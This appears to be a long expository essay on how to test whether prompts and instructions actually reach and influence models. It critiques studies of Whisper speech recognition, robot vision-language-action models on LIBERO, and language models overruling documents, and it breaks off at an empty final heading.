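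With a hosted model, the provider assembles the tokens and the researcher can inspect only the request. Cochran and colleagues audited their requests after unexpectedly finding that their prompts made no detectable difference to the error rate on oral-history cassettes. They confirmed that the same code produced their prompts and the production tool's, and that it attached the prompt to every call. The logged prompt lengths for all 420 transcriptions also matched the expected lengths. But they had logged only the number of characters, so a wrong prompt of the right length would have passed. They now recommend logging a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text.

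A correct request does not show what the provider did with it, so the next step is to compare the raw outputs before any clean-up of the text. In one interview, GPT-4o Transcribe labelled speakers by name 17 times on one side of a cassette and 11 times on another when it had the full prompt, and never without it. "Hostler", a rare railroad term from the prompt's vocabulary list, also appeared only with the full prompt. The speaker labels were the clearest evidence that the prompt had arrived, but scoring removed them, so they could not affect the error rate.

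The prompt had also improved the transcripts slightly. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate on complete phrases from the vocabulary list fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. These phrases made up only about 1.2% of the words, so the improvement lowered the overall error rate by about 0.07 percentage points, too little to show up in the overall result. Without the audit, that null result could have been mistaken for a failure to deliver the prompt to the model.

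Words in a transcript that could only have come from the prompt are better evidence that the context reached the model than a difference between transcripts, because a hosted model can give different transcripts for identical requests. Cochran and colleagues reran four cassette sides five times in each condition. The full prompt's apparent effect on GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate ranged from a 10.2-point decrease to a 25.0-point increase, depending on the side and the run. Switching off random sampling removes most of this variation when the model runs on the researcher's own computer.

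If the software provides probabilities, they allow a finer check. When the context reaches a neural network, changing it will almost always change the probability of the correct transcript in some decimal place, even if the model has learned to disregard the context. Exactly equal probabilities under different contexts therefore suggest that the contexts never reached the model. Rounding can also change the probabilities slightly between runs, so the same prompt needs to be run twice for comparison.

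### Choosing a positive control

A positive control tests both whether the context reaches the model and whether the model responds to it. OpenAI's guide contains several suitable controls for Whisper. It uses two recordings, one of a news podcast and one of a man describing plans for a barbecue with two friends.

| Prompt | What changed |
|---|---|
| "president biden." | The name kept its capitals |
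| Several sentences in lower case | The whole transcript was in lower case |
| "Friends: Aimee, Shawn" | "Amy and Sean" became "Aimee and Shawn" |
| A glossary with Aimee, Shawn, BBQ, Whisky, Doughnuts and Omelet | The two names and "doughnuts" changed, but "barbecue" and "whiskey" did not |
| The same words in a sentence | "BBQ" and "whisky" also appeared |

The first prompt did not change the capitals, although prompts clearly reached the model in the other examples. A control may therefore fail because its prompt is too weak, so a researcher should try a longer or more natural prompt before concluding that the model ignores its context. The glossary and the sentence contain nearly the same words, but the sentence had more effect, perhaps because it looks more like a transcript.

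Prompting with the correct transcript is a better check for some recognisers than for others. Whisper treats its prompt as the text that came just before the audio, so a correct transcript implies that the speaker has already said the whole sentence and is about to say something else. Cochran and colleagues cite a 2025 study of children reading aloud in which prompts derived from the text the children were reading made transcripts worse, while irrelevant text made them better. If a correct transcript changes nothing, the prompt may not be reaching Whisper, but a fairer test is to change the prompt's style and see whether the output's style changes too.

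The control has to use the same input slot as the context under test. Changing Whisper's language marker can alter the output dramatically, but this does not show that text in the earlier-text slot reaches the model. The measure must also detect the change. Many speech tests convert everything to lower case before scoring, which would hide the effect of the lower-case prompt.

If the control works in the same code and on the same recordings, a null result with other prompts is unlikely to mean that the context never reached the model. The result is evidence about those prompts, though it may still have several explanations.

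### Whisper-small on professional speech

ProfASR-Bench, the source of the medical recordings with a car-repair prompt, reports no control of this kind. It has 3,200 sentences from finance, medicine, law and technology. Piskala generated the text with the language model Claude 3.7 and the audio with a speech synthesiser, then gave Whisper-small five kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Word error rate (%) | Sentences with any error (%) |
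|---|---|---|
| None | 9.98 | 52.56 |
| Speaker profile | 9.95 | 52.44 |
| Field and speaker profile | 9.95 | 52.38 |
| Correct transcript | 9.92 | 52.44 |
| Wrong field | 9.95 | 52.50 |

A speaker profile that named the right field lowered the error rate by 0.03 points, and so did one that named the wrong field. Supplying the correct transcript lowered it by 0.06 points. According to Piskala, the results suggest "weak prompt utilization".

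The evidence does not fully support that reading. Piskala calls the differences statistically insignificant on the assumption that their confidence intervals overlap, but gives no intervals for them. A caption elsewhere in the paper still contains a note to add intervals. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are unlikely to matter in practice, but intervals for the paired differences would show how large an effect the test could have missed.

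The benchmark is mainly meant to test names and technical terms, for which Piskala reports "modest, model-dependent gains". But the results for the five prompts include only the two measures in the table, so readers can't tell whether any prompt improved the transcription of drug names. The scoring also removes capitals and punctuation and standardises abbreviations, so it would miss many of the style changes that Whisper prompts are good at producing. Piskala extends the conclusion to a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, but gives results by prompt only for Whisper-small.

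The prompts gave Whisper-small little useful information. One profile was "This is British female speaking", which doesn't indicate what the speaker will say. Each benchmark item also has a preceding sentence, the kind of text Whisper's prompt slot is meant for, but none of the five conditions includes it.

In the oracle condition, the prompt is supposed to be the correct transcript, which contains everything Whisper-small needs. Yet it lowered the error rate on medical sentences by only 0.18 points, from 15.8% without a prompt. Redundancy can't explain so small a gain, because the model made plenty of mistakes that the transcript could have corrected. Whisper-small may have ignored the transcript, or the transcript may never have reached it. Piskala also writes that the prompts follow templates "that exclude reference text", which may apply only to the other conditions. If the software excluded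 reference text in every condition, the oracle prompt did not contain the correct transcript.

The error counts differ slightly between prompts, which is weak evidence that at least some prompts reached Whisper-small. Out of 3,200 sentences, 1,682 had an error with no prompt, 1,680 with the wrong field, 1,678 with the correct transcript and 1,676 with the right field and profile. If no prompt had arrived and the model always gave the same transcript for the same input, these counts would be equal. But Whisper's standard code retries a segment with random sampling when the first attempt looks unreliable, so a few sentences could change even if no prompt arrived. A second run without a prompt would show how many sentences change by chance.

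It is still unclear whether the prompt reaches the model. Piskala's public repository lists one file for running Whisper and another for the prompt settings, but its front page doesn't explain how the prompt gets from the settings to Whisper. The paper doesn't report checking the token sequence either. Printing that sequence for a single recording, or running the lower-case control through the same code, would probably settle the question.

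### Tests in which prompts changed Whisper's output

Other tests have found large effects of prompts on Whisper. Jogi and colleagues gave Whisper-large lists of 70 words, some of which occurred in the recording. Averaged over 11 datasets, the error rate on listed words fell from 23.7% to 18.0%, but the error rate on all other words rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. The overall rate rose from 10.3% to 12.1%, with increases on six datasets and decreases on five. Jogi and colleagues attribute the overall increase to the mismatch between a word list and the preceding transcript that Whisper expects. The prompts clearly reached the model, but a test that used only the overall error rate on a few of these datasets might have found almost no effect, since the gains and losses could cancel.

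These results don't show that Whisper-small could have used Piskala's prompts. Whisper-large is a much bigger model, and the 11 datasets are real speech, which is often harder to recognise than synthetic speech and so leaves more for a prompt to influence. Cochran and colleagues describe a closer comparison, an earlier study by Cochran in which domain prompts roughly halved the error rates of Whisper-small and Whisper-medium on air-traffic control recordings. Whisper-small can therefore use a prompt in some circumstances. But the air-traffic prompts shared much of their vocabulary with the recordings, and the gain was larger where they shared more. The prompt "This is from the financial domain" shares very little vocabulary with a sentence about profit margins.

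### Picking the best of several topics

Yang, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Do Prompts Really Prompt?*, tested Whisper-large-v3 with prompts much like Piskala's. They used GigaSpeech, a collection of English recordings labelled by topic, and the parts of ASCEND, a collection of conversations, that were entirely in Mandarin or entirely in English. They wrote ten templates, such as "This utterance is about arts", and filled each one with every topic, so they tested the recordings on each topic with both the right topic and all the wrong ones.

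The table gives average error rates over the ten templates, with prompts in the language of the speech. For the "best topic" column, Yang and colleagues took whichever topic gave the lowest error on each set of recordings.

| Speech | Topics | No prompt | Right topic | Best topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaSpeech | 4 | 4.28 | 5.50 | 4.90 |
| ASCEND, Mandarin | 5 | 12.21 | 15.63 | 14.92 |
| ASCEND, English | 5 | 22.58 | 23.55 | 22.69 |

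On GigaSpeech, prompting the largest version of Whisper with a short statement of the right topic raised its error rate by 1.22 points. Yang and colleagues had switched off sampling, so this is good evidence that the prompts reached the model and affected its output.

They also conclude that Whisper is "greatly enhanced by irrelevant and incorrect information", because the best topic gave a lower error rate than the right one by up to 11%. But the best topic is the minimum over all the topics, including the right one. If E(t) is the error rate with topic t, then

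min over t of E(t) ≤ E(right topic)

whatever the model does. The best score could equal the score with the right topic, but it could never be worse. Any scatter among the topics creates an apparent gain from wrong information. If four topics have the same true effect and their measured error rates vary around it with a standard deviation of s, the lowest is on average about 1.03s below the right one. For GigaSpeech, a scatter of 0.58 points would produce the whole gap of 0.60. Even the best topics also left Whisper worse off on average than no prompt did.

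A fair comparison would compare the right topic with the average of the wrong ones. A researcher who wants to know whether one particular wrong topic helps can choose it using half of the recordings and score it on the other half. Choosing a prompt by its score and then reporting that score can also make a model look fragile, as when a researcher tries ten wrong prompts and reports only the most harmful.

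Yang and colleagues also counted how often the right topic gave the lowest error, which they call the topic-following rate. They describe the results as markedly unsatisfactory, but the rates need to be compared with chance, which is a quarter for four topics and a fifth for five.

| Speech | Right topic came first | Rate (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaSpeech | 7 of 40 | 17.5 | 25 |
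| ASCEND, Mandarin | 11 of 50 | 22.0 | 20 |
| ASCEND, English | 15 of 50 | 30.0 | 20 |

Each count is within two standard errors of chance, treating the trials as independent. This supports a modest version of the paper's main claim, that Whisper showed no clear sign of using the topic. It does not suggest that wrong topics are better than right ones. With rates so close to chance, it is unsurprising that templates with higher topic-following rates did not have lower error rates.

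The results for English prompts on the Mandarin recordings don't fit this pattern. The right topic came first in 19 of 50 cases, or 38%. That would be well above chance if the cases were independent, but all ten templates used the same recordings, so this is much weaker evidence than 50 separate trials would be. The English prompts also gave a lower error rate than the Mandarin ones, 13.24% compared with 15.63%. The language of a prompt made more difference than its topic, which is further evidence that the text was reaching the model.

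### Language markers that Whisper is said to ignore

Yang and colleagues also tested the language markers that follow the prompt. They used recordings in which speakers mix two languages within a sentence, and gave Whisper a marker for each language. In the mismatched condition, they replaced one of the markers with the marker for a language nobody in the recording spoke.

For one set of recordings in Mandarin and English, the error rates were:

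| Markers | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mandarin and English | 26.76 |
| Mandarin and Italian | 50.05 |
| Mandarin and Spanish | 54.24 |
| Mandarin and French | 58.85 |

The worst case is an increase of 120%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Whisper ignores the incorrect marker and concentrates on the correct one, because it wrote Mandarin, not French, when given the markers for both. It also translated English phrases into Mandarin, and the number of Mandarin words it wrote rose from 29,491 to 46,729.

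Whisper did not write French, so its rate of following the wrong marker was probably low, but the harm was still very large. The mismatched condition replaced the English marker with a French one, so either adding French or removing English could have caused the harm. The French marker may have had no effect, and Whisper may have translated the English phrases because the English marker was missing. A condition with only the Mandarin marker would test this. If its error rate were also about 59%, the harm would come from removing the English marker, not from adding the French one. Without this condition, the results can't support the claim that Whisper ignores wrong markers.

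The same problem can occur with ordinary text. Replacing "warfarin" with "heparin" in a prompt removes a correct name and adds a wrong one, and only a run with neither name can separate the two effects.

### Controls in tests of newer recognisers

Several tests from 2026 include a condition that serves as a positive control, though the researchers do not always call it one. In *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on 250 Mandarin names in synthetic speech. The context was the previous exchange between a user and an assistant, given to the models as text in the results below. The score is the percentage of names transcribed correctly.

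| Previous exchange | Qwen3-Omni | Step-Audio-2-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| On an unrelated topic | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| On the same topic, without the name | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| With the correct name | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| With the name wrong, then corrected | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| With the name wrong throughout | 67.6 | 52.8 |

Adding an exchange on the same topic left Qwen3-Omni's score unchanged at 74.0%. This could have happened if the context never reached the model, but an exchange containing the correct name, supplied in the same slot, raised the score by 21.6 points, so the context was getting through. The unchanged score is therefore evidence that the topic alone gave Qwen3-Omni no net help with these names.

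The topic did contain usable information. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-Omni on similar dialogues, and it scored 83.2% when given an exchange on the same topic. A version fine-tuned and tested without any exchange scored 76.8%. The original model had apparently not learned to use such information.

With an unrelated exchange as context, Qwen3-Omni got 14 fewer of the 250 names right, a drop of 5.6 points. In RACE-Bench, wrong lists of names did not change the same model's overall error rate. The two tests use different kinds of context and different measures, so these results do not contradict each other.

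A context that makes a model's output worse can also show that the context reached the model. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) describes a test in which recognition got worse when random text from other TED talks replaced a recording's true earlier transcript. The replacement could not have had this effect if the model had never received the text.

When wrong context does no harm, the evidence that context reaches the model has to come from a gain with the right context. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) reports that lists of relevant words significantly reduced errors on those words for three recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Qwen3-Omni and VibeVoice-ASR. Lists of only irrelevant words made no significant difference, even when they were longer. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, the right list lowered GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate on names by 11.7 points, while the wrong list changed it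 by only 1.0 point. In both cases, the gain from the right list shows that the prompt was not dropped, so the lack of harm must be due to the model or the test items.

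## Explaining why the wrong context made no difference

A wrong context may do no harm because it never reached the model, because the items didn't need it, or because there were too few items to detect a difference that would matter. Once these explanations are ruled out, the cause must lie in how the model treats its context. The model may ignore the context. It may use only a few keywords, so that a wrong context with familiar keywords works as well as the right one. Or it may read the whole context but follow the main input or what it learned in training when the context conflicts with them.

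All three explanations can account for the same average score, but they predict different results in follow-up experiments. For example, if a safety classifier's policy is "Forbid threats and allow insults", a researcher can keep the meaning and replace the keywords ("Forbid statements of intent to hurt someone and allow rude remarks"), or keep the words and change the meaning ("Allow threats and forbid insults").

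| Follow-up experiment | Ignores the context | Uses keywords | Reads it and overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the meaning, replace the keywords | No change | Output changes | No change |
| Keep the words, change the meaning | No change | No change | Output changes if the new meaning is acceptable |
| Make the wrong context more plausible | No change | No change if the keywords stay the same | Follows it more often |
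| Ask for something only the context contains | Cannot answer | Answers if keywords are enough | Answers |

Robot studies provide detailed examples, because a robot that disregards its instruction still does something, and a researcher can see what.

### Rewritten instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm. Its main input is the camera view, and its context is a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks split evenly into four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

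In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten models. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by about 62 percentage points on average. Rewriting the instruction lowered it by 25.3 points, the second smallest drop. The researchers considered three hypotheses: the models cope well with new wording, match keywords, or make little use of language and rely on what they see. The researchers favoured the last, and concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

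The rewriting test is poorly suited to this question because the new instructions meant the same as the old ones. A robot that understands any wording will do as well as before, and so will a robot that ignores its instructions. A drop in performance is more informative, since new wording can't affect a robot that ignores its instructions. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, the model at the centre of Fei and colleagues' argument, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. They describe it as barely affected, but it failed more than six times as often, which is evidence against the claim that it ignores instructions completely.

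### Blank instructions

Fei and colleagues next left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its performance dropped sharply only on Long. Fei and colleagues suggest that longer tasks force the model to use the instruction.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test in *When Vision Overrides Language* and found the large loss on a different suite. The table gives their success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The column for rewritten instructions comes from the final benchmark of Fei and colleagues, which leaves out tasks that most models solved, so small differences between that column and the others mean little.

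| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, original | OpenVLA-OFT, rewritten | OpenVLA-OFT, blank | π0.5, original | π0.5, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 53.2 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |

The two studies agree on Object and conflict on Long. The results of Fang and colleagues fit the design of the suites better. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a robot can't tell from the camera image which one the user wants. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what both models scored. In the other suites, the task can usually be inferred from the scene. The rewriting results also suggest that language matters most on Goal.

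The instruction was therefore redundant on Object, so blanking it shows only that OpenVLA-OFT can do without it there. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar case on 24 household tasks, where a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and a model trained with them succeeded 47.8% of the time.

On Spatial, Object and Long, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with a rewritten one, so it may have gotten almost no information from the new wording. On Goal, it scored 43 points higher with the rewritten instruction than with none, but 45 points lower than with the original.

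How much a model depends on its instruction varies with what the camera shows. OpenVLA-OFT has a separately trained version for each suite, so its scores aren't evidence of this variation within a single model. But π0.5 is a single model trained on all four suites, and its success without an instruction ranged from 10.2% to 71.6%. With rewritten instructions, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites scored 98.5% on Object and 47.6% on Goal.

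### Naming a different target

To make success on the Object suite depend on the instruction, Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. But a robot could interpret the new instruction correctly and still fail because it had never learned to grasp the sauce from that position, so this result alone doesn't show that the robots ignored the instruction.

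The robots' actual behavior is much stronger evidence. In nearly all the runs Fei and colleagues examined, the robot carried out the original task instead of the new one. A robot that understood the request but lacked the skill would more likely have reached for the sauce and fumbled. The researchers illustrate this with five cases but don't count how often it happened.

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for familiar LIBERO scenes and counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had been trained to do in that scene.

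| Model | Touched the named object (%) | Completed the new task (%) | Completed the old task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The percentage for the old task measures how often the robot did that task without being given the instruction for it, so a higher percentage means worse instruction following.

They also tested how many of the failures were due to inability. In one group of scenes, they removed the object from the old task and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%, so the robots had been able to do many of the tasks they had failed. Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, and testing scenes with an unrelated object removed would show how much that helped. The robots still failed 60% of attempts, so inability or misunderstanding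 may also explain some of the failures.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, used a different control. They wrote a script that read the target from the instruction, looked up its true position and moved the arm there. It completed 90 of 100 Object tasks with changed targets, while π0.5 completed 11%. The tasks were therefore possible, though this doesn't show that π0.5 had the skills for them.

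Nonsense instructions are weaker evidence than they can seem, because they give the robot no competing request to follow. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a request for salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made nearly the same movements and picked up the dressing. They concluded that the instruction contributes little to the robot's decisions. But this task could also be inferred from the scene.

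Their scores for changed instructions have a separate problem. Chen and colleagues report that the released code gave the model the original instruction but scored it on the new task. After they corrected this, π0.5 completed 53.0% of the changed tasks on Spatial, 21.2% on Goal, 17.0% on Long and 11.0% on Object.

### Robots that do a third task

If a robot ignores its instruction, changing the instruction can't change what it does. Chen and colleagues used this to test the idea directly. They ran π0.5 on 381 altered tasks, and a person watched each run and labelled what the robot did. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar behaviour. On the Goal suite, where the alterations included new verbs and new objects, the 120 runs divided as follows:

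| What the robot did | Runs |
|---|---|
| The original task | 55 |
| A different task from its training | 44 |
| The requested task, or nearly | 15 |
| Nothing coherent | 6 |

The 44 runs in the second row are strong evidence that the robot does not ignore language. In these runs, the new instruction made it switch to another task it had practised instead of the one requested. This happened in 21 of 30 runs when several parts of the instruction changed at once.

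Chen and colleagues explain this as a kind of lookup. In the notation used so far, the robot behaves roughly as if

p(y | x, c) = p(y | k(c))

where k(c) is the trained instruction that most resembles c. The formula exaggerates, because the camera still guides the movement. In nine runs, they left the instruction alone, put a different object where the named one usually stood, and shifted that object by 10 cm. Every time, the robot tracked the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. It could see where the object was, but it had chosen its target by habit.

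Training can produce this behaviour without any fault in the software. If all the demonstrations of an instruction use the same narrow set of movements, a model can fit the data equally well by looking up the movement from the instruction or by working out what the instruction means in the scene.

A lookup also explains why scoring only success or failure is so uninformative here, since different kinds of failure get the same score. Performing the old task suggests that the changed words had no effect, performing a third task shows that they had one, and reaching for the right object but dropping it suggests a lack of skill.

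### Do keywords explain it?

Fei and colleagues thought keyword matching unlikely, because some of their rewrites replaced the keywords and performance hardly fell. But that was an average over suites where the scene often reveals the task. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, tested π0 and π0.5 with instructions altered in more specific ways. These are the success rates before they applied their own improvements:

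| Suites | Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Original | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| All four | Words in random order | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| All four | "Do something" or similar | 26.3 | 46.9 |
| All four | Blank | 25.2 | 50.1 |
| Goal | Lightly reworded | 91.4 | 95.0 |
| Goal | Irrelevant phrase added | 55.8 | 93.2 |
| Goal | Other objects mentioned | 42.4 | 68.6 |
| Goal | Objects described indirectly | 7.4 | 30.4 |

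Scrambling the words did little harm, but removing them did a lot. This is consistent with the model matching keywords but doesn't prove it, since a person could also guess the meaning of "cabinet the bottle on wine put". Changing the word order is a good test only when the same words can describe two tasks. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl" would be a suitable pair if the robot can do both.

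The indirect descriptions are stronger evidence. One replaced "wine bottle" with "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". On Goal, where the scene doesn't show which task is meant, π0 succeeded 7.4% of the time, less than it would have by always performing one of the ten tasks. This undermines the argument against keywords. But the descriptions are long and strange, so a model that tried to interpret the whole sentence might fail too.

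Instructions that mention other objects give better evidence about π0.5. One began "Regardless of the drawers being open or closed" and then asked the robot to put the wine bottle on the cabinet. π0.5 lost about 26 points with these additions, but only about 2 with irrelevant phrases such as "Once you've got a steady hold". Extra length therefore can't explain the loss, and the names of objects from other tasks probably drew the robot away from the requested task. π0 lost 36 points even with the irrelevant phrases, so its results don't separate the effect of extra length from the effect of naming other objects.

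Chen and colleagues tested how well shared words predict the robot's mistakes. They took 45 Goal runs in which π0.5 had performed some other trained task, and ranked the ten trained instructions by how closely their words matched the altered one. The task the robot performed came first in 22 runs, compared with about 5 expected by chance. When they instead ranked the instructions by the internal state each one produced in π0.5 with the same picture, the performed task came first in 34 runs. Shared words explain many of the mistakes, but the model's internal state carries further information about which task it will perform.

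### Following the instruction through the model

Looking inside the model can separate an instruction that never affects the action from one that affects it and then loses out. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, did this for π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long tasks and a method called activation patching:

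1. Run the model with the original instruction and save its internal activations.
2. Run it with an altered instruction and measure how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one.
3. Repeat the altered run with the saved activations pasted in at one layer, and see how much the error changes.

A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Both models reacted strongly to a blank instruction and even more to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". They reacted little to synonyms or to the names of objects that were not in the scene. In both models, the instruction had much of its effect in the early layers of the part that generates movements.

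The layer-by-layer results are less reliable for π0.5 than for GR00T N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the patching effect with a method that needs less compute than full patching, then checked the estimates against full patching on some layers. The correlation between the two was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5.

The study shows that the instruction influences the movement, but not that the models use it appropriately, because the error is always measured against the original demonstration. If the demonstrated arm moved to the left plate and the altered instruction names the right one, a robot that correctly turns right moves away from the demonstration, so its error rises. The error also rises if the altered instruction makes the robot move at random. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this, and suggest letting the robot act on the changed instruction or comparing its movement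 with one that would be correct for that instruction.

Chen and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. While π0.5 carried out one task, they repeatedly replaced the internal state that guides its movements with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 runs without the replacement. The inserted state included the other task's picture as well as its instruction, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of language. In a separate check, they kept the picture fixed and changed only the instruction's contribution. The planned movement then shifted more towards the matching trained task than towards the others.

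### Instructions that lose to the image

An instruction can push a robot in the right direction and still lose to a stronger push from the image. Fang and colleagues devised a method to correct this that also works as a diagnostic test. At each step they compute the movement with the instruction and the movement without it, then exaggerate the difference:

movement = blank + ω × (instructed − blank)

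Setting ω = 1 gives the model's usual behaviour. If the model ignores its instruction, the two movements are identical, so changing ω has no effect.

With ω at 1.5, π0.5 touched the named object in 40.5% of runs instead of 30.8%, and completed the old task in 43.5% instead of 60.9%. The instruction was therefore already having some of the right effect on π0.5, but too weakly. With ω at 3, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 5.8% of runs instead of 4.7%, so it is fair to say that this model ignores the instruction on these tasks. Success on the new task rose less than success on the old task fell, reaching 16.8% for π0.5, so some of the exaggerated movements were probably just worse.

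### Looking for models that pass

A robot passes if it changes its action when the instruction calls for a different one, and keeps it when only the wording changes. A score on reworded instructions can't show that a robot does both. *APT* (2026) presents a training method meant to improve instruction following, and its model scored a respectable 77.6% on the rewritten instructions of LIBERO-Plus, but a robot could get a similar score from recognising the scene alone.

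Some measures of robustness reward ignoring the instruction. Zhan and colleagues include blank instructions in their average, and their full method raised π0.5's success on these from 50.1% to 70.3%, which means the robot more often performed a task that nobody had requested. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to keep its actions the same when its inputs change in ways that preserve the meaning. This is the right goal for true paraphrases, but tests should also include inputs whose meaning has changed, to check that the model hasn't learned to ignore language.

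Models have improved only partly at following instructions whose meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on extra demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. On the 381 altered tasks, the model did what was required, or nearly, in 48% of runs, up from 27%, though part of the training procedure had also changed. When an instruction named a new destination for a bowl, the robot still used the old destination in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the robot still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in its training had involved the bowl, so the model could complete those tasks without using the object's name.

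On a real arm, Fang and colleagues combined π0.5 with a separate model that saw only the images, and exaggerated the difference between the two. In two scenes, one of them with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the robot touched the named object in all ten trials of each instruction. It therefore passed the test for choosing the object, though in a small number of scenes.

### When a model overrules what it reads

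When the context conflicts with what a language model learned in training, the model often answers from its training. In the earlier olanzapine example, GPT-4o gave the document's dose when it was 45 mg but not when it was 300 mg. A model that ignored the document would have given its own answer, 20 mg, both times.

A simple calculation shows why plausibility matters. Suppose a reader weighs a document's answer w against the answer it already favours:

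odds of w after reading = odds of w before reading × r

Here r is the probability that the document gives w if w is true, divided by the probability that it gives w if the reader's own answer is true. Suppose r is 50. If the odds of 45 mg were 1 to 10 beforehand, they become 5 to 1, and the reader changes its answer. If the odds of 300 mg were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 20, and the reader keeps its answer. Language models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but a model that weighs evidence should show the same pattern. The first test for overruling is to use a graded range of wrong answers, as in the olanzapine study, and plot how often the model follows the document. A rate near zero across the whole range suggests that the model ignores the document or treats its own answer as certain.

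A researcher can separate those two possibilities by putting a fact the model can't already know in the same sentence as the contested one, such as "The clinic in room 214 gives olanzapine at up to 300 mg a day." If the model answers "214" when asked for the room and "20 mg" when asked for the dose, it can read the sentence and probably overruled the stated dose. If it can't give the room number either, the document isn't affecting its answers. Removing the old target in the robot experiment follows the same logic, because it takes away the alternative that competes with the context.

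A conflict with the context can lower the model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer, just as a wrong prompt can make "warfarin" less likely without changing the transcript. If "20 mg" becomes less likely when the document gives the olanzapine dose as 300 mg, the number alone could be the cause. Another document that gives 300 mg as the dose of a different drug can test this. If confidence falls only when 300 mg is the olanzapine dose, the model has connected the number with the drug, which keyword matching wouldn't explain.

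The most direct sign that a model read the wrong context is that it objects to it. A model that writes "the document gives 300 mg, but the usual maximum is 20 mg" has read the figure. The lack of an objection is much weaker evidence that the model missed the error, because many prompts ask only for a short answer. Asking the model to point out errors can help, but it also changes the task, so it should be done in a separate run. A model that finds the error when asked may still have overlooked it in the original test.

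### When overruling is the right response

Whether a model should overrule its context depends on which source ought to decide the question. If a document gives a dose that is ten times too high, a medical assistant should reject it and tell the user that the document looks wrong. A speech recogniser should write the drug name that was spoken, whatever the prompt lists. But a model should use a company's new refund limit from a document instead of the old one it learned in training, because the document is more recent. A safety classifier should apply the developer's policy even where that policy differs from the rules the classifier learned, because the developer is entitled to set the policy. It is harder to decide whether a judge model may overrule its reference answer.

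The robots that fetched soup when asked for sauce had no such justification. The sauce was there, the request was reasonable, and nothing in the scene made soup a better choice. Even if the sauce had been missing, the robots should have stopped and reported it instead of fetching the soup.

A test of this judgement also needs questions that the model gets wrong on its own, paired with documents that give the right answer, so that using a document can improve the answer. If the model rejects 90% of the false documents and 90% of these true ones, it isn't distinguishing true documents from false ones.

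## Separating what a prompt says from the form it takes

A wrong prompt can help a model almost as much as the right one. The benefit B is then large, the harm H is negative, and the content effect C is close to zero. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found both this pattern and its opposite in one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The context was eight labeled texts, placed before a new text for the model to label. In the mismatched condition, all eight labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy on two tasks with two possible labels each.

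| Task | Right labels | No examples | Reversed labels | B | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 78.4 | 40.6 | 71.6 | 37.8 | −31.0 | 6.8 |
| Is a film review positive? | 92.5 | 90.4 | 47.4 | 2.1 | 43.0 | 45.1 |

On the first task, examples with every label wrong raised accuracy by 31 points, so something other than the pairing of texts with labels must have helped. Without examples, the model did worse than chance, perhaps because it strongly favoured one answer, and seeing both labels may have corrected that. On film reviews, the model already did well without examples, and the reversed labels cut its accuracy almost in half.

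Apart from its content, a prompt can supply:

- the answer format, such as one word instead of a paragraph
- the set of possible labels, such as "allow" and "forbid"
- the kind of text to expect, such as film reviews or chat messages
- extra tokens, which change a model's internal state even if they mean nothing

A safety classifier might do better with another company's policy than with none, only because the policy shows which verdicts are possible. A prompt's form can help less if the researcher only compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, because the model then can't lose points for answering in the wrong format.

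### Misleading instructions

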